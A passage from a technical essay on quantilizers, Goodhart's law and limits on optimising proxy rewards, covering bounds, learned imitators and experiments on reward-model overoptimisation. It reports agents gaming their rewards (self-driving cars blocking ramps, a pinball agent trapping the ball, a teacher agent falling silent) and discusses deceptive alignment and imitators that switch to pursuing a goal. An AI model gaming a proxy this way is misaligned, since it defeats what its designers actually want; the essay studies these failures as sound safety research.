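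Rare disasters lead to a large penalty under this assumption. With the invented emergency, the charity's k is only 2, but its σ is about 19.9. For a 0.1-quantilizer, the variance penalty is about 60, while the penalty from the budget k is 18. At q = 0.01, both are 198. A designer who knows k and σ, and knows that there are no hidden benefits, can use the smaller penalty.

### Correlation between the score and true value

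Designers may find it more natural to ask how well U tracks true value than how much hidden value varies. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines an "r-correlated proxy" as one that has a positive correlation of r with true reward across the situations and actions that arise under a base policy. In one example, a few self-driving cars influence the flow of simulated traffic. Average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes when these cars drive as people do. But cars that maximise average speed block the motorway's entrance ramps, which speeds up the traffic already on the motorway and leaves everyone else waiting.

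Their Theorem 5.1 gives a lower limit on the improvement in true reward for any policy that stays within what the base policy sometimes does. For a quantilizer making a single choice, it becomes

gain in V ≥ (1/r) × (gain in U − √((1 − r²)(1/q − 1))),

with each gain measured in that quantity's own standard deviations under D. The proof rescales U and V to have a mean of zero and a variance of 1, then subtracts r times V from U. What remains has variance 1 − r², and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits how much of it selection can pick up.

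Selection is certain to help if the expression in the outer brackets is positive. On a bell curve, the correlation this requires rises quickly with the strength of selection:

| Selection | Correlation needed |
|---|---|
| Top half | 0.60 |
| Top tenth | 0.81 |
| Top hundredth | 0.96 |
| Top thousandth | 0.994 |

The condition cannot be weakened if correlation is the only assumption. If a quantilizer's gain in U falls short, selection would lower some possible true value with the same correlation. Selection that fails the condition is not necessarily harmful, though. For every r between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct cases in which some policy improves both the proxy and the true reward, yet their bound is not positive for any policy.

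In the charity's table, U and V have a correlation of −0.51, so U isn't a correlated proxy. The negative correlation is due entirely to one plan, the invented emergency. Without that plan, the correlation is 0.97, which would justify selecting the top hundredth if the values followed a bell curve. A charity whose records happened to include no bad day would see a correlation of 0.97.

### Thin tails

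A limit on variance still allows rare, very large losses. The designer may be willing to assume that such losses are as rare as on a bell curve. Hidden value with this property is called sub-Gaussian. Formally, the average of e^(t(μ − I)) under D is at most e^(t²σ²/2) for every positive t, where μ is the person's average hidden value.

A quantilizer takes no action more than 1/q times as often as the person, so its own average of e^(t(μ − I)) is at most 1/q times as large. The exponential of an average never exceeds the average of the exponential, and taking logarithms gives

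penalty ≤ ln(1/q)/t + tσ²/2.

The value of t that makes the right-hand side smallest turns it into σ√(2 ln(1/q)). The table compares the penalties, all measured against imitation.

| What the designer assumes | Penalty at q = 0.1 | Penalty at q = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden losses average at most k, no hidden benefits | 9k | 99k |
| The size of the error averages at most k | 9k | 99k |
| Hidden value has variance at most σ² | 3σ | 9.95σ |
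| Hidden value is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ | 2.15σ | 3.03σ |
| No hidden value below −b, unlimited benefits | b − k | b − k |

With thin tails, the penalty grows at nearly the same rate as the gain in U on a bell curve (1.75 standard deviations for the top tenth and 2.67 for the top hundredth), so the argument that strong selection multiplies the risk faster than the reward no longer applies. Selecting the top hundredth is then worthwhile if σ is below 0.88 standard deviations of U, and selecting the top thousandth is worthwhile if σ is below 0.91.

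The fundraiser example shows what this assumption rules out. When she invents an emergency, the hidden value is about ten standard deviations below her average. If hidden value were sub-Gaussian with σ equal to its standard deviation, an action this bad would have a probability of less than one in 10²¹, but she does it one time in a hundred. A designer can use this assumption to justify strong selection only if they have some reason, apart from a clean record, to believe that the task contains no such actions.

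### When selection stops raising true value

All these penalties are for the worst case, in which errors are related to selection in the most harmful way possible. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) ask what happens if errors are independent of true value. They write U = V + X, where V is true value and X is the error, or the hidden value with its sign reversed. In part of their analysis, they consider only actions whose U exceeds a threshold t, which is the same as quantilizing with q equal to the probability of exceeding t.

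Two of the theorems describe what happens as the threshold rises and q shrinks towards zero. Both assume that X and V are independent and that V has a finite mean.

- Theorem 5 concerns heavy-tailed errors. X must be subexponential, which means that for large x, the sum of two independent errors is about twice as likely to exceed x as one error is. The tail of V must also be much lighter than that of X: for some p above 1, t^p × P(V > t)/P(X > t) must shrink to zero. The average V of the selected actions then returns to the average V of all actions.
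- Theorem 6 concerns light-tailed errors. P(X > t + 1)/P(X > t) must shrink to zero, as it does on a bell curve, and V must have no upper limit. The average V of the selected actions then grows without limit.

A simplified case shows why the tails matter. Suppose V follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The error is usually 0, but for one action in a thousand, chosen regardless of V, it is 100. The top tenth of actions by U has an average V of 1.74, and the top hundredth has an average of 2.43. The top thousandth consists entirely of actions with the large error, so its average V is 0, the same as the average over all actions. The quantilizer with the highest average V keeps slightly less than the top hundredth.

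If the error instead follows a bell curve as wide as V's, half of any gain in U is, on average, a gain in V. The top tenth then has an average V of 1.24, the top hundredth has 1.88, and stricter selection always raises the average further.

"Catastrophic" is a strong word for the outcome in Theorem 5. On average, the selected actions are neither better nor worse than the person's. A designer who selected too hard would have wasted the effort and believed a greatly inflated score. This outcome is much milder than Taylor's worst case because independent errors affect good and bad actions alike.

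Kwa and colleagues also show that a penalty on KL divergence does not protect against heavy tails. By their Theorem 1, for any heavy-tailed distribution of scores with a finite mean, any target M and any positive ε, there is another distribution with a mean above M and a KL divergence from the original below ε. The construction raises the probability of a score above t to c/t, which adds about c to the mean. As t grows, the divergence shrinks to zero, because extreme scores are not rare enough in the original distribution to make it large. Theorem 3 extends this result to language model policies. Theorem 2 shows that with light tails, a small divergence allows only a small change in the mean.

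A comment on *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* helps explain the failure. It points out that almost any way of restraining a policy is optimal for some worst-case problem, so the designer should ask which problem is the real one. A KL penalty of strength β is optimal against the worst hidden loss L, which may be negative, for which the average of e^(L/β) under D is at most 1. Anyone who relies on the penalty as a guarantee is therefore assuming that hidden loss has exponentially thin tails under D.

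Quantilizers and best-of-N avoid this failure because they limit how much more likely each action can become. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) studies best-of-N with rewards whose tails shrink at least as fast as e^(−x^θ), up to scale, which includes some heavy tails (θ below 1). The achievable reward grows only like (ln N)^(1/θ), so the score cannot become arbitrarily large while the policy barely changes. For θ = 1/2 and N = 100, (ln N)² is about 21, compared with about 2 for the √(ln N) that applies to a bell curve. Scores can still be inflated, but only with a good deal of selection.

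Another remedy Kwa and colleagues discuss is to clip the score or squeeze it into a limited range, which gives it light tails. They warn that a trading system with clipped rewards would ignore the difference between a large loss and a ruinous one. Squeezing the score has no effect on a quantilizer, because it leaves the ranking unchanged. Clipping helps only by creating ties. If all scores above the 90th percentile count as equal, a quantilizer that divides probability among ties in proportion to D never selects more strongly than one that samples from the top tenth.

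### Errors connected with true value

These results depend heavily on the assumption that the error is independent of true value, and Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that real errors seem to violate it. They give an example in which the errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of true value. V follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. When V is between −1 and 1, the error follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2, and otherwise U equals V.

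Very high scores then come almost entirely from ordinary actions with large errors, because a true value of 10 is far rarer than an error of 9. The paper gives the limit of the average V as 0, but it should be 1. Ordinary actions with V near 1 need a smaller error to reach the threshold, and as the threshold rises, they make up nearly all the ordinary actions that reach it. Either way, true value stops improving while the score rises without limit, even though the errors have light tails and no average bias.

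Selection can also be harmful when error and true value are related. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) gives an example in which true value is never negative and averages 1, and actions with less of it tend to have larger, heavy-tailed errors. The paper proves that true value in this example falls to its minimum as the score rises to its maximum. Its formulas imply that the fraction q of actions with the largest errors has an average true value of exactly q. At high scores the error makes up nearly all of U, so a 0.01-quantilizer would get a true value of roughly 0.01, compared with 1 for imitation.

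*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) distinguishes three cases. If true value has the heavier tail, optimisation remains useful ("benign" Goodhart). As the tail of the error becomes relatively heavier, the correlation between U and V among the selected actions shrinks to zero, and further optimisation is useless ("weak"). The correlation may then turn negative, in which case further optimisation lowers true value ("strong"). Whether selection is useless or harmful depends on how errors and true value are related, so it cannot be determined from the heaviness of the tails alone.

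Mild selection can be worthwhile even if strong selection is disastrous. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) calls this "Goldilocks' Law". In its model, a sufficiently capable agent that maximises a proxy causes catastrophe unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about what people want. However little information is available, there is still some proxy for which a sufficiently constrained agent improves on the present level, provided that some policies are better than others. This is somewhat encouraging for light quantilizing, but the theorem shows only that a suitable proxy exists, not that the designer's proxy is suitable.

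### Cutting off the top of the ranking

If the highest scores are mostly errors, it seems natural to discard them. When one action in a thousand has an error of 100, dropping every action with U above 50 removes all of the errors and almost nothing else. The top thousandth of the remaining actions has an average V of 3.37 instead of 0.

Whether this is optimal depends on what the designer knows about the error. Under Taylor's assumption, as the charity's case showed, excluding the top-scoring actions gives a worse guarantee. At the other extreme, a designer who knows the full distributions of V and X can calculate the expected true value at each score and choose the action for which it is highest. There is then no reason to randomise, because randomising protects against errors whose location is unknown.

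*Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* works out a case between these two. The designer has a probability distribution for each plan's true value instead of a single score, and the distribution is narrow for familiar plans and wide for strange ones. The designer also knows that these distributions are right on average over ordinary plans, in the sense that the average of −log(the density given to the true value) is at most some number B. The best policy against the worst case is often a quantilizer, but it leaves out the upper end of the ranking when the estimates there are too noisy.

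This is because being wrong about a noisy estimate uses up less of B. Suppose a familiar plan has an estimated value of 10 with a standard deviation of 1, and a strange plan has an estimated value of 12 with a standard deviation of 10. A true value one standard deviation below the estimate is equally surprising for both, but it leaves the familiar plan worth 9 and the strange one worth 2. A commenter on the post argues that the best policy always rescales a subset of the original distribution. This policy is in effect still a quantilizer, but it ranks plans by a pessimistic estimate of their value, which moves high-scoring strange plans down the ranking.

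This is probably closer to what people have in mind when they ask why a quantilizer keeps the strangest actions. It also makes the result depend on the designer's estimates of uncertainty, which have to be wide where an action's value is hard to judge. The charity's assistant would avoid the invented emergency only if it had some sign that a plan raising twice as much as any other was unusually hard to judge.

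Small mistakes about the error can matter too. If the occasional error is 4 rather than 100, the affected actions get scores that good actions also reach. About three quarters of the actions that score 4 then do so only because of the error, and the average true value of all actions with that score is about 1. A designer who expected errors of 100, and so cut off only scores above 50, would keep these actions and believe they were worth 4.

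## Repeated decisions and imitators learned from data

Taylor's bound covers a single choice from a human policy D that the system knows exactly. Most assistants make many choices and have to learn D from records of what people did. Repeated choices strengthen the case for imitating D rather than selecting among human-like actions at every step. Errors in the learned policy weaken the guarantees for both methods, but usually more for selection.

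### Selecting at every step

Suppose the charity's assistant writes an appeal every month for twenty months. Each month the fundraiser would be equally likely to write a calm appeal or an urgent one, and urgent appeals raise slightly more. An assistant that applies a 0.5-quantilizer every month always writes the urgent one.

This makes no single choice more than twice as likely as it was under D. But the fundraiser would send twenty urgent appeals in a row only once in 2²⁰ (1,048,576) attempts, while the assistant always does. If such a run makes donors stop believing the charity, the assistant is certain to cause a loss that the fundraiser hardly ever would.

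Quantilizing each of T steps can make a sequence of actions up to (1/q)^T times as likely. At q = 0.1, ten steps can make a sequence ten billion times as likely. The gain in U grows only in proportion to T. If each step's scores follow a bell curve, selecting from the top half at each of twenty steps gains about 16 standard deviations of one step's U. The penalty is k(2²⁰ − 1), where k is now the person's average hidden loss over the whole sequence. Selection therefore has the better guarantee only if k is below about 0.000015 standard deviations, compared with 0.80 for a single choice.

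Very light selection keeps the factor down. To hold it to 10 over twenty steps, the assistant has to keep the top 89% of actions at each step, which gains about 4.2 standard deviations in total. Keeping the top tenth of whole twenty-step sequences also limits the factor to 10, but gains about 7.8 standard deviations if the steps' scores are independent.

Taylor illustrates the difference with two games. In each, a player names a number between 0 and 1 and receives that much utility, and the base distribution is uniform. She compares quantilizing each game separately at q = 1/8 with quantilizing the pair together at q = 1/8. The table adds imitation and a stricter quantilizer for the pair.

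| Method | Pairs it chooses from | Expected U | Largest increase in hidden loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | All pairs | 1.00 | 1 time |
| Quantilize each game at 1/8 | Both numbers at least 0.875 | 1.88 | 64 times |
| Quantilize the pair at 1/8 | Sum at least 1.5 | 1.67 | 8 times |
| Quantilize the pair at 1/64 | Sum at least 1.82 | 1.88 | 64 times |

In the worst case, all the hidden loss falls on pairs where both numbers are at least 0.875, which make up 1/64 of all pairs. Quantilizing each game separately always selects one of these pairs, while quantilizing the pair at 1/8 selects one of them one time in eight. The last row has the same worst-case factor as separate selection and a slightly higher expected U (1.882 against 1.875), as Taylor's optimality theorem implies.

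### Why losses may not add up

The compounding disappears if the games are independent and the hidden loss of a pair is the sum of a loss for each choice. Each game's expected loss is then at most 1/q times the person's, so the total expected loss is also at most 1/q times the person's total. For the twenty appeals, the factor would be 2 instead of a million.

Taylor warns against relying on this. She imagines a system that buys or sells one share every minute, with a base distribution that is equally likely to do either. Another computer records each trade as a 0 or a 1 and, after a million trades, runs the record as a program. Some sequence of trades spells out a dangerous program, and a system that produced it would cause a disaster that random trading would practically never cause. But each trade in the sequence has a probability of one half, so a designer who assumes that the harm from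 separate trades adds up would conclude that the system does at most twice as much harm as random trading.

She thinks quantilizing decisions separately is usually harmless, and she doesn't claim that doing so for each trade would produce the dangerous program. Her example shows that the assumption fails to exclude behaviour it should. She leaves open whether a weaker assumption could permit separate quantilizing and still rule out the program.

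The problem can also arise in less contrived cases. Shah notes that the steps of a long-term plan build on one another, so their costs are not independent. For example, donors can tolerate one urgent appeal but perhaps not twenty. An exact imitator avoids the problem because it follows every sequence of actions, however long, exactly as often as the person would.

### Quantilizing whole plans

Shah's remedy is to treat the full sequence as one large action and quantilize over that. The k/q bound then applies again, with k as the average hidden loss of a whole plan. His one-in-a-million quantilizer selects among whole plans in this way.

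Finding a plan in the best millionth requires sampling about a million complete plans, or twenty million monthly choices in the charity's case. An assistant that drew two appeals each month and kept the better one would need only forty draws, and its worst-case factor would also be about a million. If scores are independent and follow a bell curve, searching over complete plans gains about 22 standard deviations of a single month's score, while choosing month by month gains about 11. The full search therefore needs half a million times as many samples to gain about twice as much under the same limit on harm, which makes step-by-step selection tempting.

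A whole plan also has to account for how the world responds. What the fundraiser writes in June depends on how donors answered in May, so the assistant must either commit to a fixed plan or simulate the donors' replies. If the simulation is wrong, selection may favour plans that work only in the simulation.

A designer also cannot repeat the process indefinitely to obtain a more capable system. Shah describes quantilizing as amplifying the human policy in a way that limits but does not prevent drift from what people want. He suggests that people might learn from the system, become more capable while remaining as safe as before, and then supply a better D for the next quantilizer. The bound would start afresh only if people did remain as safe.

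### Limiting time in each state

Vanessa Kosoy's *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* avoids the exponential factor without searching over whole plans. It assumes a Markov decision process, in which the current state and the action taken determine the chances of each next state. The hidden penalty depends on the state, is never negative and adds up over time. Kosoy shows that a policy's guarantee is then its expected reward minus k times the largest factor by which it increases the share of time spent in any state, compared with the person. (Later steps count for less in both the reward and the share of time.)

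In the monthly appeals example, suppose donors are weary whenever the last ten appeals were all urgent, and the charity loses something each month they are weary. In the long run, the fundraiser would leave them weary in one month out of 1,024. The 0.5-quantilizer leaves them weary every month from the tenth onwards. The total loss here is the sum of the monthly losses, but selection still multiplies it about a thousandfold, because each choice changes the state in which the next one is made.

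Kosoy's calculation includes how often weary months occur. If a policy makes no state more than three times as common as it is under the fundraiser, its expected hidden loss is at most 3k, however long it runs. The best policy may have to randomise, as a quantilizer does, but a computer can find it in polynomial time, so the problem is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimisation.

However, the designer must know how the states change, and the harm must depend only on the current state. In Taylor's trading example, the harm depends on a million past trades. Including the whole trading record in the state would meet the second requirement, but every possible history would then be a separate state, and the method would become much like quantilizing whole plans.

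*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* instead uses a quantilising agent that selects only once. After exploring all the states, the agent picks one at random from those with high reward and stays there, so the risk comes from that one choice, however many steps follow.

The paper tests this on a small grid with one corrupt tile, which displays a reward of 1 but is worth nothing, and up to four good tiles worth 0.9. With four good tiles and a threshold of 0.8, the quantilising agent's average true reward was 0.77. Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, settled on the corrupt tile and averaged 0.01. Results varied widely between runs, since a quantilising agent that happens to pick the corrupt tile also stays there. With only one good tile, the quantilising agent averaged 0.05 at the same threshold, so the method needs many good states.

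In most real tasks, a system can't earn its reward by staying in one state. Choosing at random among high-scoring policies isn't a safe substitute, because most of them may be different routes to the same corrupt state. The paper's general agent therefore assigns each policy its own set of reward-giving states, with no overlap between sets, and favours policies with larger sets. If a policy earns its reward in many states, they are unlikely to all be corrupt.

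The guarantee is weak if the agent spends most of its time travelling between these places. With a threshold of 0.1 and one corrupt state in ten, the bound on regret is 0.91 per step, and the worst possible regret is 1. The agent would also have to estimate the value of every fixed policy, and the paper offers the definition for theoretical purposes only.

### How an imitator's errors enter the bound

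A system that learns from records has only an estimate M of the human policy D. For a quantilizer built on M, Taylor's bound is 1/q times M's expected hidden loss, which may be larger than the person's.

Suppose M assigns 0.1% probability to an appeal that threatens donors. No fundraiser would send it, and it has a hidden loss of 1,000. Imitating with M adds 1 to the expected hidden loss. If threats raise the most money, a 0.1-quantilizer sends one 1% of the time, which adds 10, and a 0.001-quantilizer always sends one, which adds 1,000. With the exact D, no quantilizer would send a threat. Selection multiplies the harm from an error whenever the mistaken action scores well on U. Jermyn worried about rare samples from a generative model for the same reason.

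Ordinary training does little to prevent this. It reduces the KL divergence of the person from the imitator, which is an average over the actions the person takes, so an action she never takes doesn't appear in it. An imitator that copies her perfectly 99.9% of the time and otherwise threatens donors has a divergence of only 0.001. As Cohen and colleagues point out, a new policy can stay very close to such an imitator and still have an infinite divergence from the person.

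Long tasks also increase an imitator's own errors. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, cite a result of Ross and Bagnell for an imitator with an error rate of ε per action in the situations its demonstrator reaches. When the imitator acts for itself over T steps, its errors are bounded by T²ε, because one mistake can lead to unfamiliar situations and further mistakes. With ε = 0.1% and T = 20, the bound is 0.4. Better training can reduce it to Tε, or 0.02, where the system can more or less recover from mistakes. Even the T²ε bound grows much more slowly with T than the (1/q)^T of step-by-step selection.

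### Where the randomness comes from

A commenter discussing Shah's summary asked what a quantilizer would select from if machine learning became very good at predicting people. The algorithm might predict one particular action with near certainty. If its predictions were less certain, the spread might reflect its own mistakes more than the person's behaviour.

This could be a serious problem for strong selection. Suppose M gives 99.9% of its probability to the letter the fundraiser will write. If every other output scores higher, a 0.001-quantilizer chooses only from the remaining 0.1%, which may consist entirely of errors.

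Shah admitted that he had no great answer. His intuition was that people fail to take many plans because they didn't think of them, not because they considered and rejected them. The system could therefore vary the starting conditions and collect the resulting actions, predicting what the person would choose if the options came in a different order, the room were slightly warmer, or she had just thought of some random word. He conceded that each variation can do harm in some cases, since changing the temperature worsens decisions about whether to wear a jacket, but he expected most to be fine.

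This fits the fundraiser, whose choice depends on which ideas come to her that day. But the k in the bound then becomes the average hidden loss of her choices under all these imagined conditions, and the charity has records only of what she did under real ones.

### Staying close to a learned imitator

Cohen and colleagues ask how far a limit on KL divergence can restrain a capable system when the policy it must stay close to is a learned imitator. They study an ideal imitator that uses Solomonoff induction. It gives an initial weight to every computer program that could have generated the person's actions, halving the weight for each extra bit of program length, and updates the weights after each action.

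Suppose something happens that has never happened before. For every program that fits the record, another behaves identically until this event and then pursues U almost perfectly, so it fits the record equally well. This switching program is longer only by the bits needed to describe U, the event and the target level of performance, plus a small constant. If it is n bits longer, the imitator gives it at least 1/2ⁿ times the weight of the original, even though no person would behave that way.

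A policy can therefore pursue U almost perfectly after the event while keeping its total KL divergence from the imitator to roughly n bits, however long it runs. This matters for safety if near-perfect pursuit of U is harmful, as Cohen and colleagues assume. More training data hardly helps, because although it makes the simplest event that has not yet occurred more complex, they prove that this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

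A quantilizer over whole plans does better. If n is 100, a one-in-a-million quantilizer can raise the probability of switching only to about one in 10²⁴. Selecting at every step may not be as safe. If a person would take each step of the harmful course half the time, as in Taylor's trading example, a 0.5-quantilizer can double the probability of every step, which makes a hundred-step course certain. But if the course begins with an action that people practically never take, the limit on that one step still keeps the whole course very unlikely.

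The theorem shows that such a policy exists, but training might not find it. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that Solomonoff induction is unrealistic. They defend it as a formal version of extremely careful and open-minded reasoning, so its failure is a warning about learning systems that come closer to that ideal.

They looked for the same pattern in the base version of Mixtral, a language model trained only to predict text. An agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and a program that rates sentiment gave it more reward the more positive the student's replies were. Mixtral wrote the student's replies and was also the policy the agent had to stay close to. The agent had a KL budget of 10 or 20 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits) for a conversation of 256 tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

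When allowed 20 nats of divergence, the agent learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns half the maximum reward, and once both sides were silent, staying silent added almost nothing to the divergence. When allowed 10 nats, the agent did this only some of the time. A quantilizer that keeps the best one in 22,000 conversations can use up to 10 nats, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to a student. If they are right, the agent was further from human teachers than from the model that imitated them.

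In longer conversations with the same total budget, the agent was silent about as often with a 10-nat budget and more often with a 20-nat budget, even though the divergence per token was lower. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to monitor the total divergence. Another language model compared transcripts and rated the unmodified base model better than the 20-nat agent 89% of the time and better than the 10-nat agent 85% of the time.

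The harm was slight, and the experiment supports only part of the theory. It shows that a small departure from an imitator can be enough to produce a simple behaviour, even if people hardly ever behave that way. Silence was simple for reasons unrelated to its reward, so the experiment doesn't show that near-perfect pursuit of an objective would take an equally small departure.

### An imitator that asks for help

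Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the imitator with one that underestimates the probability of each action. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* describes such a system, which keeps a set of the most credible hypotheses about the person, gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it, and, with the remaining probability, asks the person to choose.

Suppose one credible hypothesis assigns 60% to the letter, 39% to the dinner and 1% to the invented emergency, while another assigns 50%, 50% and 0%. The assistant sends the letter 50% of the time, holds the dinner 39% of the time, never invents an emergency, and asks the fundraiser the remaining 11% of the time.

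If the true human policy is among the credible hypotheses, the cautious imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person does. Any policy that makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as the imitator does is therefore also within 1/q times D, which restores Taylor's bound. Cohen and colleagues prove the corresponding result for KL divergence. The system must be free to ask for help instead of acting, because the imitator's probabilities may add up to much less than one.

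The need for help declines over time. The sum of the cubes of the probabilities of asking is finite, so the system can't keep asking at a steady rate forever. In one simulation, an imitator with about half a million hypotheses chose restaurants for a travel agency's three clients, who would quit if the recommendations clearly didn't suit them. It asked for help about 490 times in 32,768 steps, and no client quit in any of 20 runs. The proven limit is far looser, at around 10⁵⁰ for that simulation if the hypotheses start with equal weights.

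The guarantee also requires the true human policy to be among the hypotheses, which *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* concedes is often infeasible. No practical version of the method exists for large models. Comparing several separately trained models might approximate it, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is strong reason to think the models cover all the relevant hypotheses.

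### Whether imitation itself is safe

Setting q = 1 would provide little protection if a learned imitator could cause a catastrophe without any selection. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) reject six arguments that an advanced imitator of humans would threaten human extinction. They argue that no person has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would accept human extinction if they did. A system that did both would be a very poor imitation of anyone, and advanced training should make imitations better.

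One opposing argument, which Cohen and Hutter attribute to David Krueger, is that an imitator may learn to optimise because "achieve this goal optimally" is often a simpler description of someone's behaviour than "achieve this goal as a human would". They reply that the imitator has to account for all its data. A model in which people act like people in most situations but like perfect optimisers in a few is more complicated than one in which they always act like people. Even the most painstaking human work also looks nothing like seizing the world's resources to make sure of success.

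Another concern is deceptive alignment, the possibility that part of the learned system has goals of its own and imitates well during training only to avoid correction. Cohen and Hutter answer that nothing in imitation training would lead such a part to represent a world that lasts beyond the next adjustment to the system. They add that during training it would only approve the output of whatever part does the imitating. A constant could do that equally well, so they expect training to gradually remove the scheming part.

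These replies are arguments about how training would go, with no experiments to back them. The opening premise is also weaker than it looks, because nobody has had the chance to take total control, so the historical record is poor evidence of what a person, or a copy of one, would do with that chance. The conclusion covers only extinction, so an imitator could satisfy it and still lie to donors as often as the fundraiser does, or somewhat more often if it had learned badly.

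Cohen and Hutter defend imitation when actions are drawn directly from the imitator. Their defence does not extend to strong selection from the same model, so it is compatible with the warning about staying close to an imitator.

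## Experiments comparing imitation, selection and optimisation

Most of the arguments so far are mathematical, and the defence of learned imitators depends on predictions about how training would go. Researchers can also compare imitation, selection and maximisation directly, on tasks where they know both the stated and the true reward. Carey did this in 2019 with three simple games, and others have since run much larger experiments with language models.

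### Three games with incomplete rewards

In three standard test environments, Carey gave the learning system a stated reward that differed from the true one. In Mountain Car, a car has to climb out of a valley and reach a finish on the right-hand hill as quickly as possible. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot has to move forwards without falling over. In Video Pinball, an Atari game, a player can keep scoring by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the true reward penalises.

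| Game | Human games | Stated reward (U) | True reward (V) | What the maximiser did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | How far right the car is at each step | −1 for every step taken | Stayed on the right-hand hill without finishing |
| Hopper | 3,835 | Average forward lean at the ankle | Steps survived plus distance travelled | Leaned forward and fell over |
| Video Pinball | 380 | Game score | Game score minus a penalty for time spent between the bumpers | Trapped the ball between the bumpers |

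Carey and a student volunteer produced the Hopper games in about four hours, and the pinball games came from a public dataset. (The two players' Hopper games, 1,462 and 2,273, add up to 3,735, so one of the published figures must be wrong.)

The imitator was a neural network trained by behavioural cloning, which means it learned to predict a person's next action. To build a quantilizer, Carey ranked complete games by stated reward and trained the same kind of network on the top fraction q of them. The reported results cover q = 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01, with five training runs each, although the methods section gives a range for q of 0.125 to 0.5. The maximisers used established reinforcement learning algorithms: SARSA for Mountain Car, PPO for Hopper and Rainbow for Video Pinball. SARSA could solve Mountain Car when it received the true reward, so its failure with the stated reward wasn't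 simply due to poor learning.

In all three games, the maximiser earned a high stated reward but a low true one, and the quantilizers beat it on true reward. They did much less well against the imitator. In Hopper, the 0.01-quantilizer was substantially better than the imitator, but the milder quantilizers were barely better. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator.

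The paper's abstract nevertheless claims that quantilization "outperforms baselines on these tasks", and the description published with the code claims that it beats both imitation and ordinary reinforcement learning in every environment. The results support the claim about reinforcement learning but not the one about imitation. Quantilization had one clear win over imitation, at one value of q, and imitation did better in two games.

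Hopper suited selection because people who leaned further forward tended to hop better, so the top 1% of games by lean also had higher true reward. PPO wasn't limited to the ways people leaned, and in its games leaning further no longer went with hopping better. In Mountain Car, lingering on the right-hand hill raises a player's stated reward but lowers the true reward, which may be why selection didn't help there.

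Taylor's k/q bound applied only to Video Pinball, because only that game's hidden value is never positive. In theory, quantilizing should therefore have done best there, but it did best in Hopper. In Video Pinball, stricter selection didn't even raise the stated reward consistently, so something had gone wrong even in optimising the stated reward. Carey points out that the networks saw only a sample of human play and could only approximate the quantilizer's distribution. Selection makes both problems worse by discarding data. At q = 0.01, about 38 games remain for Hopper, nine for Mountain Car and only four for Video Pinball, where the network also has to interpret images. The k/q bound doesn't account for this loss of data.

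The winning Hopper policy wasn't strictly a quantilizer, because it applied the average of its predictions of human actions instead of sampling from them. Its networks predicted whether a person would push each joint forwards, backwards or not at all. If a person would push forwards half the time and backwards half the time, the average is no push, which that person might never choose. Taylor's bound requires actions to be drawn at random from what people do, so it doesn't cover this policy, which produced the experiment's one clear success over imitation.

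### Selecting among a language model's answers

Language models make it easier to vary the strength of selection. Taking a single answer from a model trained on human writing is roughly imitation, and taking the best of N answers approximates a quantilizer with q = 1/N. Reinforcement learning can move the model further from its original behaviour.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, ran the early experiments that later work builds on. They first fine-tuned GPT-3 models on human-written answers. Human ratings are expensive, so they replaced human judgement with a large reward model, a network that scores answers. Its score corresponds to V. They used it to label pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models to predict the labels. A smaller model's score corresponds to U.

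As they optimised U more strongly, V first rose and then fell, both with best-of-N and with reinforcement learning. They measured optimisation by d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and found that these formulas fitted the results:

best-of-N: V = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: V = d(α − β log d)

Here V is the gain over the starting model, and α and β depend on the reward model and its training data. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using results up to N = 1,000, then tested it successfully up to N = 60,000.

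According to the formulas, selection continues to beat imitation for some distance past the peak in V. For best-of-N, V peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to the starting model's level at d = α/β, where the KL divergence is four times as large. If V peaked at N = 19, for example, best-of-N would remain better than a single answer until N was about 8,000. For reinforcement learning, the gain disappears when the KL divergence is e², or about 7.4, times its value at the peak.

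The formula for best-of-N also suggests that reward-model errors do much less harm on average than in Taylor's worst case. The term βd², which lowers V, is β times the KL divergence, so it grows roughly with the logarithm of N. Between N = 10 and N = 60,000 it increases about sevenfold, while the worst-case limit on hidden loss increases 6,000-fold. This favours selection if the errors that matter resemble those in the experiment.

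V was higher after optimisation when the reward model was larger or was trained on more data, although a reward model trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly did better than guessing. A KL penalty during reinforcement learning did not improve the V reached at a given divergence. It acted like stopping the training early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

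Overoptimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a language model directly on preferences, with GPT-4 judging the answers. The formula for overoptimisation in reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. Correcting for the tendency to prefer longer answers didn't prevent overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

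### Thousands of samples on problems with known answers

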